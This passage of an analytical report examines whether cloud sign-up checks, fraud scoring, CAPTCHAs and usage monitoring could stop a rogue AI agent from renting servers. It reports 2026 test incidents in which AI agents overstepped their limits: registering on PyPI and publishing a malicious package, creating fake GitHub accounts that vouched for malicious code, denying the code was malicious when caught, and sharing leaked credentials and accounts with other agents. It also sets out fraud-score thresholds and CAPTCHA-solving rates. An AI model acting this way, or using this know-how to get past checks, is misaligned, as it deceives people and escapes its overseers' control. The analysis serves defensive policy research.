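The rule would barely affect a rogue agent that wanted one server. National Law Review calculates that the threshold equals about 758 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, so a server with eight of them would use about 1% of it. The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. It mainly requires data centres to find out where their customers' owners are based, and a customer could meet that requirement without showing a face.

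The rule could still help indirectly. A foreign data centre that starts screening customers to satisfy its chip supplier might also screen small ones, particularly if its linked sites count towards the same threshold. But the rule's future is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside its export rules. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it clearer authority, but Congress hasn't passed it.

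### Cloud providers as intermediaries for regulators

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes making identity checks part of a wider system of AI oversight. Governments would work through cloud providers, much as they already use airlines to verify passengers and banks to stop money laundering. Providers would secure AI systems, record how much computing power customers use, verify customers and some of their activities, and cut off those who break the rules.

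The paper recommends extending identification to domestic customers, which would close the largest gap in the 2024 proposal. It also gives an enforcement example close to the rogue agent case, in which a provider disables an AI system whose behaviour is uncontrollable, such as one that spreads like a computer worm. The provider could do that without identifying the customer, but it would have to notice the behaviour.

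However, Heim and colleagues designed the scheme for companies that build frontier models, and expect it to cover customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also applies KYC only above a set amount of computing power, where providers would have to refuse unverified users. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audited records of large chip buyers' identities, owners and intended uses. A rogue agent that rented a few GPUs would fall below any such threshold. To cover it, providers would have to identify nearly everyone who rents a GPU, which would make the objections to cloud KYC more serious.

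Cost is the best-quantified objection to identity checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its 2024 proposal would cost the industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide largely because the low estimate is based on 25 affected companies and the high one on 1,837. Per company, that is roughly $11,000 to $93,000 a year, which would be negligible for a large cloud provider but might matter to a small hosting company. The bureau also expected identification and record-keeping to take an employee 20 minutes per customer. For a server that rents for a few dollars a month, that labour could cost more than the first month's rent.

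Commenters also raised privacy concerns, particularly about compliance with European and Californian data protection laws. The department replied that these laws either didn't protect the information it wanted or allowed exemptions. That reply didn't address the risk that criminals could steal the copies of passports that providers store, even though KYC is partly meant to guard against stolen identities. The proposal did call for safeguards such as encryption and limits on which employees could see the records.

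Some commenters doubted that identification would work, arguing that malicious actors are skilled enough to avoid it. The Maryland results partly support this view, since most of the document checks performed badly. But some products did much better, so a rule that set a maximum error rate could achieve more than one that let providers choose the method.

Another worry is that customers would move abroad. Commenters in the 2024 document raised it about separate powers to restrict accounts linked to particular countries or people. Heim and colleagues take the problem seriously enough to say that their scheme's success depends on many countries adopting it. A rogue agent could probably move more easily than a company, because it has no staff, offices or local customers to leave behind.

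### Stolen identities and hired strangers

An agent's lack of a body matters only when a provider requires a live face. Someone can pay with another person's card details without looking like that person, and can use a copy of another person's genuine passport the same way if the provider checks only the document. False accept rates for forgeries don't apply to the passport, because it is real. Whether an agent succeeds with stolen details then depends on fraud screening and how soon the victim notices.

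A live face check makes this much harder, because the thief has to resemble the victim and pass the liveness test. An agent would have to do both with generated images. The better systems in the Maryland tests would probably stop most crude attempts, but without figures for AI-generated faces, nobody can say whether they would stop 99% of good fakes or far fewer. An agent that took over an existing customer's account could avoid the check unless the provider repeated it. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to verify customers' information periodically, but not with a new selfie.

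A more serious problem for the argument is that an agent could pay a stranger to open an account. The stranger could show a genuine passport and their own live face, and would pass even a perfect identity check. Criminals already pay people to open bank accounts for them.

An agent could hire someone to pass an identity check for it, although it would then no longer be unaided in the sense used here. If many people would accept such work without asking who was paying, even a universal face check would mainly mean that the agent had to find and pay a willing person, possibly before it had a computer of its own on which to earn the money.

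The agent would also depend on him afterwards. The account would be in his name, so he could ask the provider to reset the password and lock the agent out, or he could keep any money in the account. The police could find him even though they couldn't arrest the agent. An agent that wanted a hundred accounts would need many such people, or a few who each opened accounts repeatedly, and a provider can notice when the same face or passport is used again and again.

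## How do fraud scores and bot tests screen new accounts?

When a provider doesn't ask for a face check, it screens new customers mainly with a fraud score, and it may add a test meant to stop bots. A rogue agent would often get a bad score because its sign-up would resemble ordinary fraud. Bot tests would do less to stop it, since the best AI model in a June 2026 benchmark solved 90% of standard puzzles.

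### How a provider scores a sign-up

When someone submits a sign-up form, the provider's software gathers signals about them. Common ones include:

- the network address, including whether it belongs to a home or a data centre and how many accounts have recently come from it
- the device and its browser settings
- the age of the email address
- the type of phone number, since companies can buy some numbers cheaply in bulk
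- the payment card, including whether its country and billing address match the rest of the form
- how quickly the customer filled in the form
- links to banned accounts, such as a shared card or device

An agent running on a server would look suspicious on the first two signals by default, because it would connect from a data centre and its browser would probably run on a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one). *Industry-leading Bot Detection*, a product page from the fraud-detection company Fingerprint, gives a sample rule that blocks any visitor with both features. That rule would suit an online shop better than a cloud provider, because many of a cloud provider's honest customers are programmers who work from rented servers.

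A statistical model then combines the signals into a score. Providers train it on past sign-ups whose outcome they know, such as accounts that turned out to have used stolen cards. The simplest models start with the overall odds of fraud and multiply them by a number for each signal.

Suppose 2% of sign-ups are fraudulent, so the starting odds of fraud are 2 to 98. If data-centre IP addresses are five times as common among fraudsters as among honest customers, signing up from one multiplies the odds by five. Suppose a new email address multiplies the odds by four and a bulk phone number by six. The provider accepts anyone with a score below 10%, refuses anyone above 60%, and reviews the rest.

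| Signals in the sign-up | Odds of fraud | Fraud score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre address | 10 to 98 | 9% | Accept |
| Data-centre address and new email address | 40 to 98 | 29% | Review |
| Data-centre address, new email address and bulk phone number | 240 to 98 | 71% | Refuse |

These numbers are invented, and multiplying them works only if the signals are independent. In practice the signals overlap, since a person with a bulk phone number probably also has a new email address, so commercial systems use models that account for combinations of signals.

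In a review, an employee may look at the case, or the provider may ask for more evidence, such as an identity document. Some bot tests leave the same choice to the website. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 shows visitors no puzzle and gives the site a risk score, which the site uses to decide whether to let them through, check further or block them, according to Lenta.ru's *Почему CAPTCHA больше не защита*, a Russian explainer.

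### Why a filter for rogue agents alone wouldn't work

Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 sign-ups, of which 20,000 (2%) are fraudulent. Its filter catches 90% of the fraudulent sign-ups and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. That makes 18,000 fraudulent and 9,800 honest sign-ups flagged, or 27,800 in total. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 2,300 hours, but it is probably worthwhile because about 65% of them are fraudulent.

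If the million sign-ups included 100 rogue agents, a filter built to find only those agents, with the same error rates, would flag 90 of them and 9,999 other customers. Reviewers would have to clear about 111 other customers for each agent they found.

A lower false positive rate would help a lot. DataDome, a bot-detection company, publishes a rate of under 0.01%, according to AIMultiple. At 0.01%, the filter would flag only about 100 other customers, so nearly half of the flagged sign-ups would be agents. But it's hard to keep false positives that low and still catch 90% of the targets. AIMultiple measured a block rate of only 16% across 92 domains that use DataDome, although some domain owners may have chosen lenient settings.

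A provider also has no past rogue agents on which to train a special filter. An agent would instead face the ordinary fraud filter, which is already running and pays for itself by stopping fraudsters. That filter would flag about 90 of the 100 agents if they all looked like typical fraudsters, and about one if they all looked like honest customers. The real number depends on how many suspicious signals an agent can avoid, and nobody has published a measurement of that for cloud sign-ups.

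As with document checks, repeated attempts help. An agent that made ten independent attempts would get past this filter at least once about 65% of the time. But reusing a card or device after a refusal would link the new sign-up to the old one and worsen the agent's score.

### Fake sign-ups and their price

Microsoft's *Cyber Signals Issue 9* (2025) reports that the company blocked about 1.6 million bot sign-up attempts an hour between April 2024 and April 2025. That is about 14 billion over the year.

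Microsoft's count of blocked sign-up attempts gives limited information about rogue agents. Microsoft also runs email and gaming services, so many of the attempts probably had nothing to do with renting computers. It has used the same number for "bot-driven or fake account sign-ups", a slightly broader category. The count also doesn't show how many other attempts succeeded.

The prices of fake accounts give a better idea of how much the defenses hinder fraudsters, because a check that was hard to pass would make the accounts expensive. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced an index of what sellers charge to pass a text-message check on more than 500 online platforms in 197 countries.

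Prices are very low in most of the countries the researchers gave figures for. In the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The average was $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo ID. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

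When the researchers bought verifications for fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another. Even at a 21% success rate, a working verification would cost about $1.24 at the average US price, less than a month's rent for most cheap servers.

A fake cloud account should cost more than the prices in the index, which mainly covers social networks, shops and apps. A phone code is often the main obstacle on those sites, while cloud providers normally also ask for a payment card. Many platforms also recognise and block numbers from bulk business services. The phone check is therefore of some use as one signal among several, but the price of passing it would barely slow down an agent that had any money.

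It is debatable whether an agent that bought a verification would still be acting alone, but the purchase seems closer to ordinary shopping than to having an accomplice. The seller supplies a phone number without giving their own name or showing their face, and may serve thousands of customers without knowing anything about them.

Governments could make these purchases harder. In April 2025, the UK became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, which hold thousands of SIM cards and sell verifications from them. After Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, sellers suspended verifications with Russian numbers in September 2025. The University of Cambridge notes that sellers in Russia still offered numbers from other countries, so a national ban may mostly move the trade elsewhere.

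### How often AI agents solve CAPTCHAs

AWS gives some new customers puzzles called CAPTCHAs. Early CAPTCHAs showed distorted letters, while later ones ask the visitor to pick out pictures or drag a puzzle piece into place. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining CAPTCHA*, describes the original idea as economic, in that the task should take little effort for a person but a lot for software, and anyone who registers accounts at machine speed has to repeat it for each one. A rogue agent that wants one server has to complete the task only once.

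*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA in a simulated browser. Success rates on plain pages ranged from 9.4% for Qwen-Max to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers then made the tests more realistic by cluttering the page, making the puzzles harder, or checking how the model had reached its answer. The table shows the results for the three best models.

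| Model | Plain page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Solving process also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |

The last two columns cover only some of the puzzle types, but that doesn't explain the drop in the final column. On the same eight types, Opus 4.6 gave the right answer 88% of the time when only the answer counted. Most of its correct answers failed when behaviour was also checked, because its clicks and drags didn't look enough like a real attempt to solve the puzzle. Tests that examine behaviour are therefore much stronger than tests that only check the answer.

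In a second benchmark, *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), people solved 94.1% of 4,000 puzzles, while three commercial models solved between 49.4% and 69.2%. A small specialised model solved about 72%, so an agent wouldn't need a frontier model to reach that level.

Both benchmarks use imitation CAPTCHAs, but Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested older models on Google's real reCAPTCHA v2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. GPT-5 did much worse because it reasoned for so long that the puzzles timed out. Roundtable sells a competing product, so it has a reason to show that CAPTCHAs fail, but its results are similar to those of the academic benchmarks.

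All of these models are older than the GPT-6 generation, so today's best models can probably solve more puzzles. CAPTCHAs still stop some agents. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) recounts a case from an Anthropic cybersecurity report in which an agent got stuck on one. But an agent that has a 60% chance of solving each puzzle and gets three tries will pass about 94% of the time. At 45%, the best score when the solving process also counted, it would still pass 83% of the time.

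Companies that sell bot defenses disagree about how far to rely on CAPTCHAs. hCaptcha says its puzzles can adapt as frontier models improve. Fingerprint's *How to Prevent Fake Signups on Your Platform* recommends CAPTCHAs only as one of several layers, because they still filter out crude bots but no longer work reliably alone. The solving rates support Fingerprint's view, at least for puzzles that check only the answer.

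### Recognising agents by how they type and scroll

A website can also watch how a visitor uses the page, without setting a puzzle. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built such a website for *FP-Agent*. It recorded how seven AI browsing agents and 56 students booked a flight, shopped and took part in a forum.

The agents typed, scrolled and moved the mouse very differently from the students. A classifier using these differences almost always distinguished the agents from people and from each other. It did much worse with only technical details of the browser and computer, because several agents shared the same ones. With both kinds of information, it reached its full accuracy after about a minute, roughly the time it takes to complete a sign-up form.

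These results come from favourable conditions, since none of the agents appeared to be hiding. Wang and colleagues expect detection to get harder as agents become more humanlike. On a task the classifier hadn't seen in training, its accuracy fell sharply if it relied on behaviour alone, but much less if it also had the browser details.

The test also included too few human sessions to establish a low false positive rate. The researchers recorded 546 and kept a fifth of them, about 109, for testing. Even if the classifier got all 109 right, its actual false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 2.7%. At that rate, a provider with 980,000 honest sign-ups would flag over 26,000 of them.

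Websites often use much weaker detection than this. When Wang and colleagues turned on the AI-blocking controls in Cloudflare's free bot management, the controls fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, probably because it identifies itself. The study didn't test Cloudflare's more advanced paid products.

DataDome found similar weaknesses when it sent ten kinds of simulated bot to popular websites. About 65.3% of the sites detected none of them, and only 2.4% stopped or challenged all ten, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (2026). Cloud providers probably do better because fraud takes their computing power as well as their money, but the results show how far ordinary practice falls behind the best methods.

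### Honest agents make automation less suspicious

Bot detection was most useful when few honest customers used bots. Many people now ask AI agents to check orders, compare products or buy things for them. Edwards (2026), writing for the security company HUMAN in *Measuring the AI-Driven Internet*, dates the change to 2025, when AI systems began to carry out transactions as well as read websites.

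*Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* notes that agents were still a tiny share of AI traffic in HUMAN's data at that point. Their use has since grown quickly on login pages, where DataDome reports that monthly AI bot traffic rose more than eightfold in the first half of 2026. Help Net Security explains that an assistant checking its user's order can at first look like a bot trying out a stolen password.

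Businesses are encouraging the change. Fortune (2026) reports that companies including Visa, Stripe and Coinbase have released command-line tools for agents, and that about a quarter of developers now design their programming interfaces mainly for agents. Over half of those developers also worry about agents getting in without permission.

The scoring model from earlier shows how much this weakens the signal. Suppose software fills in the form for 60% of fraudulent sign-ups but only 1% of honest ones. Automation is then 60 times as common among fraudsters as among honest customers, and by itself raises the fraud score from 2% to 55%. If 20% of honest customers start using agents to sign up, automation is only three times as common among fraudsters, and raises the score to 6%. A provider that accepts everyone below 10% would then accept an automated sign-up with no other signs of fraud.

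Cloud providers can't assume that a new customer who types like a machine is malicious, which makes screening harder for them than for most websites. Their customers have used scripts to manage servers for many years, so a programmer who asks an agent to open an account isn't doing anything unusual. The provider can still check the card, the phone number and any links to banned accounts.

### How US banks responded in October 2026

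Several large US banks decided to block outside AI agents from customer accounts. Reuters confirmed the restrictions on October 22, after Axios reported that banks had detected agents operating inside accounts. Some customers had given agents their usernames and passwords, and some agents reportedly tried to do things their users hadn't requested. Neither report confirmed that any customer had lost money, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*.

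The banks' measures differ:

- Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase have moved to block outside agents.
- Citi doesn't let agents log in to accounts or make transactions directly, but customers can share limited information through approved services.
- Charles Schwab blocks unauthorised agents and is developing a connection that would let them read balances without moving money.
- Bank of America restricts agents' access to accounts and wants a human to authorise any money leaving one.

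IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* quotes Schwab's chief executive as saying that the firm was blocking attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week. That is very few for a large brokerage, and could mean that few customers use agents or that Schwab fails to detect many agents.

The reports also conflict over how well banks can detect agents. A banking source told Reuters that banks usually spot and block agents that use customers' passwords, but Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* warns that banks can't reliably tell an authorised agent from a malicious bot. Both could be right, because a bank may recognise that software is using an account without knowing whose instructions it is following, and the bank doesn't need to know if it bans all outside agents.

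These agents had owners and used existing accounts, so they weren't rogue agents in the sense used here. Morgan Stanley said it hadn't seen any rogue agents on its platforms. The restrictions would still make it harder for a rogue agent to pay for a server from a victim's bank account. But a cloud provider would have difficulty copying these restrictions, because a ban on automation would drive away many of its customers.

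Some firms limit what agents can do instead of refusing them. Robinhood, a US brokerage, offers agents accounts with separate funds, spending limits and a switch that shuts the agent off, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. This approach depends on a human owner who will notice a problem and use the switch, and a rogue agent has no such owner.

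### How agents can identify themselves

Honest agents could make detection easier by identifying themselves. The oldest way to do this is the user-agent string, a line of text in which a browser or bot identifies itself to a website. Any program can copy that text, so some companies also publish the network addresses their bots use.

A newer system called Web Bot Auth uses cryptographic signatures. Each of an agent's requests is signed with a secret key held by the company that runs the agent, and a website can check the signature against the company's public key. An impostor can't produce a valid signature without the secret key, so a valid signature is much stronger evidence of identity than a name in a line of text.

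Fingerprint's *Detectable Bots Directory* sorts bots into signed, verified and unknown. The company's product page lists ChatGPT Agent and Manus as signed, and Anthropic's Claude-User, which fetches web pages at a user's request, as verified. But signing is voluntary, and Wang and colleagues found that four of the seven agents they studied, including Perplexity's Comet browser, didn't take part in Web Bot Auth. According to hCaptcha, Amazon has sent Perplexity cease-and-desist letters over Comet. hCaptcha also says that the browser disguises itself and that criminals are probably already using it.

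A valid signature shows which service sent a request, but not who is using the service or why. A missing signature doesn't expose a rogue agent, because people don't sign their requests either, so the provider still has to detect that software is filling in the form.

Signatures could still restore much of automation's value as a warning sign. Suppose again that 20% of honest customers use agents to sign up, but that 95% of those agents sign their requests. Only 1% of honest sign-ups would then involve unsigned automation. If fraudsters' bots didn't sign, unsigned automation would again be 60 times as common among fraudsters and raise the score to 55%. That would require nearly all honest agents to sign and providers to get much better at spotting unsigned automation.

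## What happened when AI agents met real sign-up checks?

In 2026, AI agents under test reached the live internet in several incidents, and some opened accounts with real organisations. CAPTCHAs and a phone check delayed one agent for hours, but it got an account by finding a service with fewer sign-up requirements. Other agents skipped sign-up and used other people's credentials. Most of what stopped the agents came after they had access. None is known to have tried to rent a server, so the incidents give only indirect evidence about cloud providers.

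### Mythos 5 registers with PyPI

The most detailed record comes from a test of Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic restricts access to because of its abilities. Anthropic had asked it to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve secret information. According to the prompt, the agent had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Infobae's *Anthropic revela el punto débil de sus agentes de IA rebeldes* (2026) dates the run to April.

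Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an agent that decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install most Python software. The agent needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, and to get an email address it needed a phone number.

The agent never got the phone number because it couldn't find a free one and failed to raise money for a paid one. It eventually found an email provider with looser sign-up requirements whose addresses PyPI accepted, and used one to register.

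The agent probably failed the phone check because it had no money. It may have needed less than a dollar, based on the average US price that the University of Cambridge gives for a text-message verification. It couldn't have paid for an hour on a GPU either.

CAPTCHAs delayed the agent but didn't stop it. TechRadar's *Anthropic reveals rogue AI agents hate CAPTCHAs, just like you* reports that it failed one that asked for five letters, another with pictures of crocodiles and a third with frogs before it passed. Infobae adds that one puzzle expired while the agent was working on it, and that it never solved a slider puzzle it met while trying to get a phone number. This is probably the case Capelouto described as an agent stuck on a CAPTCHA.

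Anthropic (2026) published a timeline that gives a rough idea of the delay. The agent started trying email providers at about action 85 of 1,881 and published its package at about action 1,395, so about 70% of the run passed between the two. Anthropic's four incidents involved runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours. If the agent worked at a steady pace, the delay would be seven hours or more, while a programmer can register in a few minutes.

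Colin Fraser, a data scientist who read the transcript, estimated that CAPTCHAs took up about 95% of it. That estimate looks too high, because nearly a quarter of the agent's actions came after it had published the package. Still, CAPTCHAs clearly took up a lot of the agent's effort.

PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely install new packages to check them. The hour was still long enough for the agent to get from a new account into one company's database, using credentials that the company's scanner had leaked.

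An hour is fairly quick for PyPI. When attackers tampered with LiteLLM, a package with 15 to 20 million installs a week, the malicious version stayed up for 2 hours and 32 minutes, according to PyPI (2026). The first report took 1 hour and 19 minutes to arrive, and PyPI took most of the remaining time to act on it. In a similar attack on another package, Telnyx, reports from people PyPI trusts triggered an automatic quarantine. The removal of the agent's package may also have started with a report, from one of the security companies that had installed it.

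PyPI's systems could check the package itself, so they didn't need to detect that the uploader was an AI. After losing the package, the agent was preparing another one when its session timed out. Anthropic discovered the incident only in July, when it reviewed old test runs. Its post that month gives the package's lifetime but not the account's.

PyPI's bot protection made the agent suspect that it was on the real internet, but one action later it reasoned that it was not. Anthropic's researchers replayed the run up to that point and asked the model why it was going ahead. It said, among other things, that it would abort if it met identity verification that looked genuine.

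That is weak evidence that an identity check would have stopped it. In cases where Mythos 5 had admitted that its actions might do real harm, the researchers also asked it why it was continuing. It stopped or scaled back in only 7% of those cases. A rogue agent that needed a server would have even less reason to back off.

### Fake GitHub accounts in AISI's tests

AISI gave its agents internet access so it could measure what they could do with the tools a human attacker would have. It ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 times in all. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs, all between July 25 and 28.

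Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages measure how often the agents went beyond their task, not how often a sign-up check let an agent through.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project on the code-sharing platform GitHub. It got past GitHub's sign-up checks and created several fake accounts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. One account proposed the change, and another posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for it.

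Other people on GitHub were much harder to get past. When a user flagged the code as malicious, the agent denied it and submitted a different version. One of the project's volunteer maintainers, who decide what goes into the code, refused to approve the change. AISI reports that the agent also considered continuing under a new identity. An agent that can easily open another account can keep trying after one is exposed.

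An agent also posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. The messages explained how to reuse the accounts it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. This is a problem for any defense that relies on sign-up checks, because the provider tests only the agent that opens the account. If one agent in ten can pass, the other nine may be able to use its account.

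It also means at least some accounts stayed open long enough for a later agent to use them. In its public post, AISI doesn't say when any accounts were closed or whether GitHub had closed any before AISI got in touch. Once contacted, GitHub confirmed that some of the activity broke its terms of service and helped AISI remove what the agents had left.

AISI ended the activity itself. On the morning of July 28, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, which came from the agent getting around some of GitHub's network restrictions. The team shut down every run within an hour. In its technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, AISI describes the agents' attempts as unsuccessful and says it knows of no real-world harm. But it thinks that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on someone being vigilant.

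AISI was in much the same position as a cloud provider with a rogue customer, because it ran the machines and could switch them off. AISI took up to three days to notice a problem. It had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, so the alert came from its general security monitoring.

### Other people's credentials at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents didn't need to pass Hugging Face's sign-up checks because they used existing accounts, whose users had accidentally exposed their credentials on the public internet. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident says that one agent found 14 of these credentials on July 10, confirmed that they could be used to make changes on the site, and shared them with other agents through an improvised message board.

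Over the next three days, agents combined exposed credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's software and ran commands on 41 of the workers that serve its datasets. At sign-up, the company could at most have checked the accounts' real owners, whose worst mistake was leaving a credential where others could find it.

An earlier episode, on May 26, was closer to renting a server. Agents in unrelated research used six exposed credentials to create a project on Hugging Face. One agent, which had no account of its own, then got the site to run a small program under a user's account. The program only relayed web traffic and was not a copy of the agent.

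Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on July 16, three days after it ended. OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until July 19, and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. On June 27, a monitoring tool had flagged odd behaviour inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test but decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

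The agents used exposed credentials for at least three days in July. OpenAI was still asking Hugging Face to replace some of the credentials around July 20, ten days after the agent found them. A provider can't simply ban a stolen account as it would a fraudster's, because the account has a legitimate owner who wants it back.

### Forms with no sign-up

On October 9, Anthropic reported milder incidents in which its models took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that these actions included submitting forms, exploiting basic software flaws and getting around limits on public data. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies.

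In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police on July 18 while practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It left the form's optional name and contact fields blank. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in or creating an account, so the case didn't test a sign-up check.

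The website accepted the tip, but the resulting notice went to spam and never reached an investigator. Officials didn't explain why, so it's unclear whether the spam filter detected anything specific to AI. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October, and then found it in the website's records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Anthropic had taken 72 days to discover the tip.

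Anthropic's agents also sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form. The New York Times reported this from anonymous sources, and UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip* adds that the applications were never processed. In both cases the website accepted the form, but the organisation behind it didn't act on it. Similarly, an agent may complete a cloud provider's sign-up form, only for the provider to refuse to activate the account or raise its GPU quota.

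In two of the other incidents, agents got resources without an account. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a test in which Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's public analysis tool, found a flaw that let it run commands on the university's server, and finished its calculations there. The server did only a small amount of work, but the agent got that computing power without registering or paying. In the second incident, Mythos 5 got public data that normally costs money, because the websites gave working access tokens to every visitor.

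### How much carries over to cloud providers

Cloud providers can use several checks that these agents never faced, as far as anyone has reported.

| Check | What happened in the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Mythos 5 failed repeatedly and then passed |
| Email address | Mythos 5 failed with several providers, then got an address that PyPI accepted |
| Phone number | Mythos 5 never obtained one |
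| Payment | Mythos 5 failed to raise money for a phone number; no agent is known to have passed a card check |
| Identity document or live face | No known attempt |
| Human review | A GitHub maintainer rejected Mythos 5's code |

Mythos 5 failed on the phone number and the payment, both of which AWS requires from every new customer. With the same skills and no money, it would very likely have failed to open an AWS account of its own. PyPI and GitHub can be less strict because their accounts are free. A company that rents out GPUs loses money when a customer doesn't pay, so it has more reason to check.

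The result could have been different for an agent with some money. A few dollars would probably have got Mythos 5 past the phone check, and it had already passed a CAPTCHA. It would still have needed a payment method that the provider accepted, and none of these incidents shows how hard one would be to get.

The agents also had help that a rogue agent wouldn't have. Their developers or testers supplied the computers and paid for every token, so Mythos 5 could take hundreds of actions on puzzles at Anthropic's expense. A rogue agent would have to pay for that computing time itself, possibly before it had earned anything, so even CAPTCHAs it eventually solved could use up a good part of its budget.

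Anthropic and AISI had both switched off the filters that normally block misuse for their tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic found that the filters on a model it sells, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. A rogue agent that called such a model over the internet would face those filters, but one running its own copy of an open model would face no developer's filters. The tests were therefore realistic for an agent with its own copy.

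The agents were all trying to finish a test, not to survive on their own, and they opened accounts only when they thought it would help. Anthropic reports that Claude didn't copy itself out of the test environment in any of the three incidents the company disclosed in July. The lack of any known attempt to rent a server is therefore weak evidence about whether the agents could have rented one.

Some of the agents may not have believed they were dealing with real companies, though the evidence from the AISI tests is mixed. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt also led agents to think they couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task, which may have pushed them towards outside accounts. Newer models may be less willing to do this. When Anthropic rebuilt the PyPI scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about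 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Those figures measure willingness, and a less willing model may be just as able to open a fake account.

These incidents can't be used to calculate a pass rate, because companies reported the runs that went wrong, and an agent that gave up at its first CAPTCHA did nothing worth reporting. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other case as serious as the four it has described. But it was looking for harm to outsiders, so its results don't show how many agents tried to register somewhere and failed.

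The answer would also depend on what counts as an attempt. Mythos 5 failed with many email providers and succeeded with one, so its success rate was low per form, but the run as a whole produced the account it needed. The rate per run matters more when an agent is free to try dozens of providers, though the rate per form is more relevant to any single provider.

The companies that own the sign-up forms can better fill the gap, because their records may include failed attempts as well as successful ones. On October 9, US officials said that AI companies must now notify the parties affected by such incidents, Ghaffary reports. If AI companies also shared the times and network addresses of their agents' visits, email and hosting companies could look up how many of the agents' sign-up attempts they had refused.

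## Can usage monitoring recognise a rogue agent among paying customers?

Providers are fairly good at spotting familiar kinds of abuse, such as cryptocurrency mining or attacks on other computers, and a rogue agent that did these things would probably trigger the same alerts. But an agent that rented a GPU server and only ran its own model would look like an ordinary AI customer. Monitoring also works better on stolen accounts than on accounts an agent opened itself, because providers can compare activity on a stolen account with the owner's past usage.

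### What a provider can see without opening a customer's files

For their proposal on cloud regulation, Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies and read the privacy policies of several large and small ones. The table shows what they found.

| Type of information | Examples | Do providers collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, payment card, network addresses, times of access | Yes |
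| Billing records | Type of machine, hours rented | Yes |
| Readings from a group of machines | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes |
| Readings from a single machine | GPU load, memory traffic | Some do |
| The work itself | Code, data, model settings | No |

Billing records are the most reliable of these, because the provider creates them and the customer can hardly alter them. They can show that an account has rented eight GPUs around the clock for a month, but not what the GPUs were doing.

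Amazon's threat detector, GuardDuty, works mostly from records of this kind. AWS's *GuardDuty foundational data sources* lists three: management commands (such as requests to create a server or change who has access), the network addresses each server exchanges data with, and the domain names servers look up. Encryption hides what a server sends, but these records still show where the data goes and how much is sent.

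Amazon and Google sell monitoring tools to customers who worry about intruders. The account holder has to turn on Amazon's GuardDuty and pay for it after a 30-day trial, and Google's equivalent for virtual machines is part of a paid security package. A rogue agent with its own account would have no reason to buy either tool, and any alerts would go to the agent.

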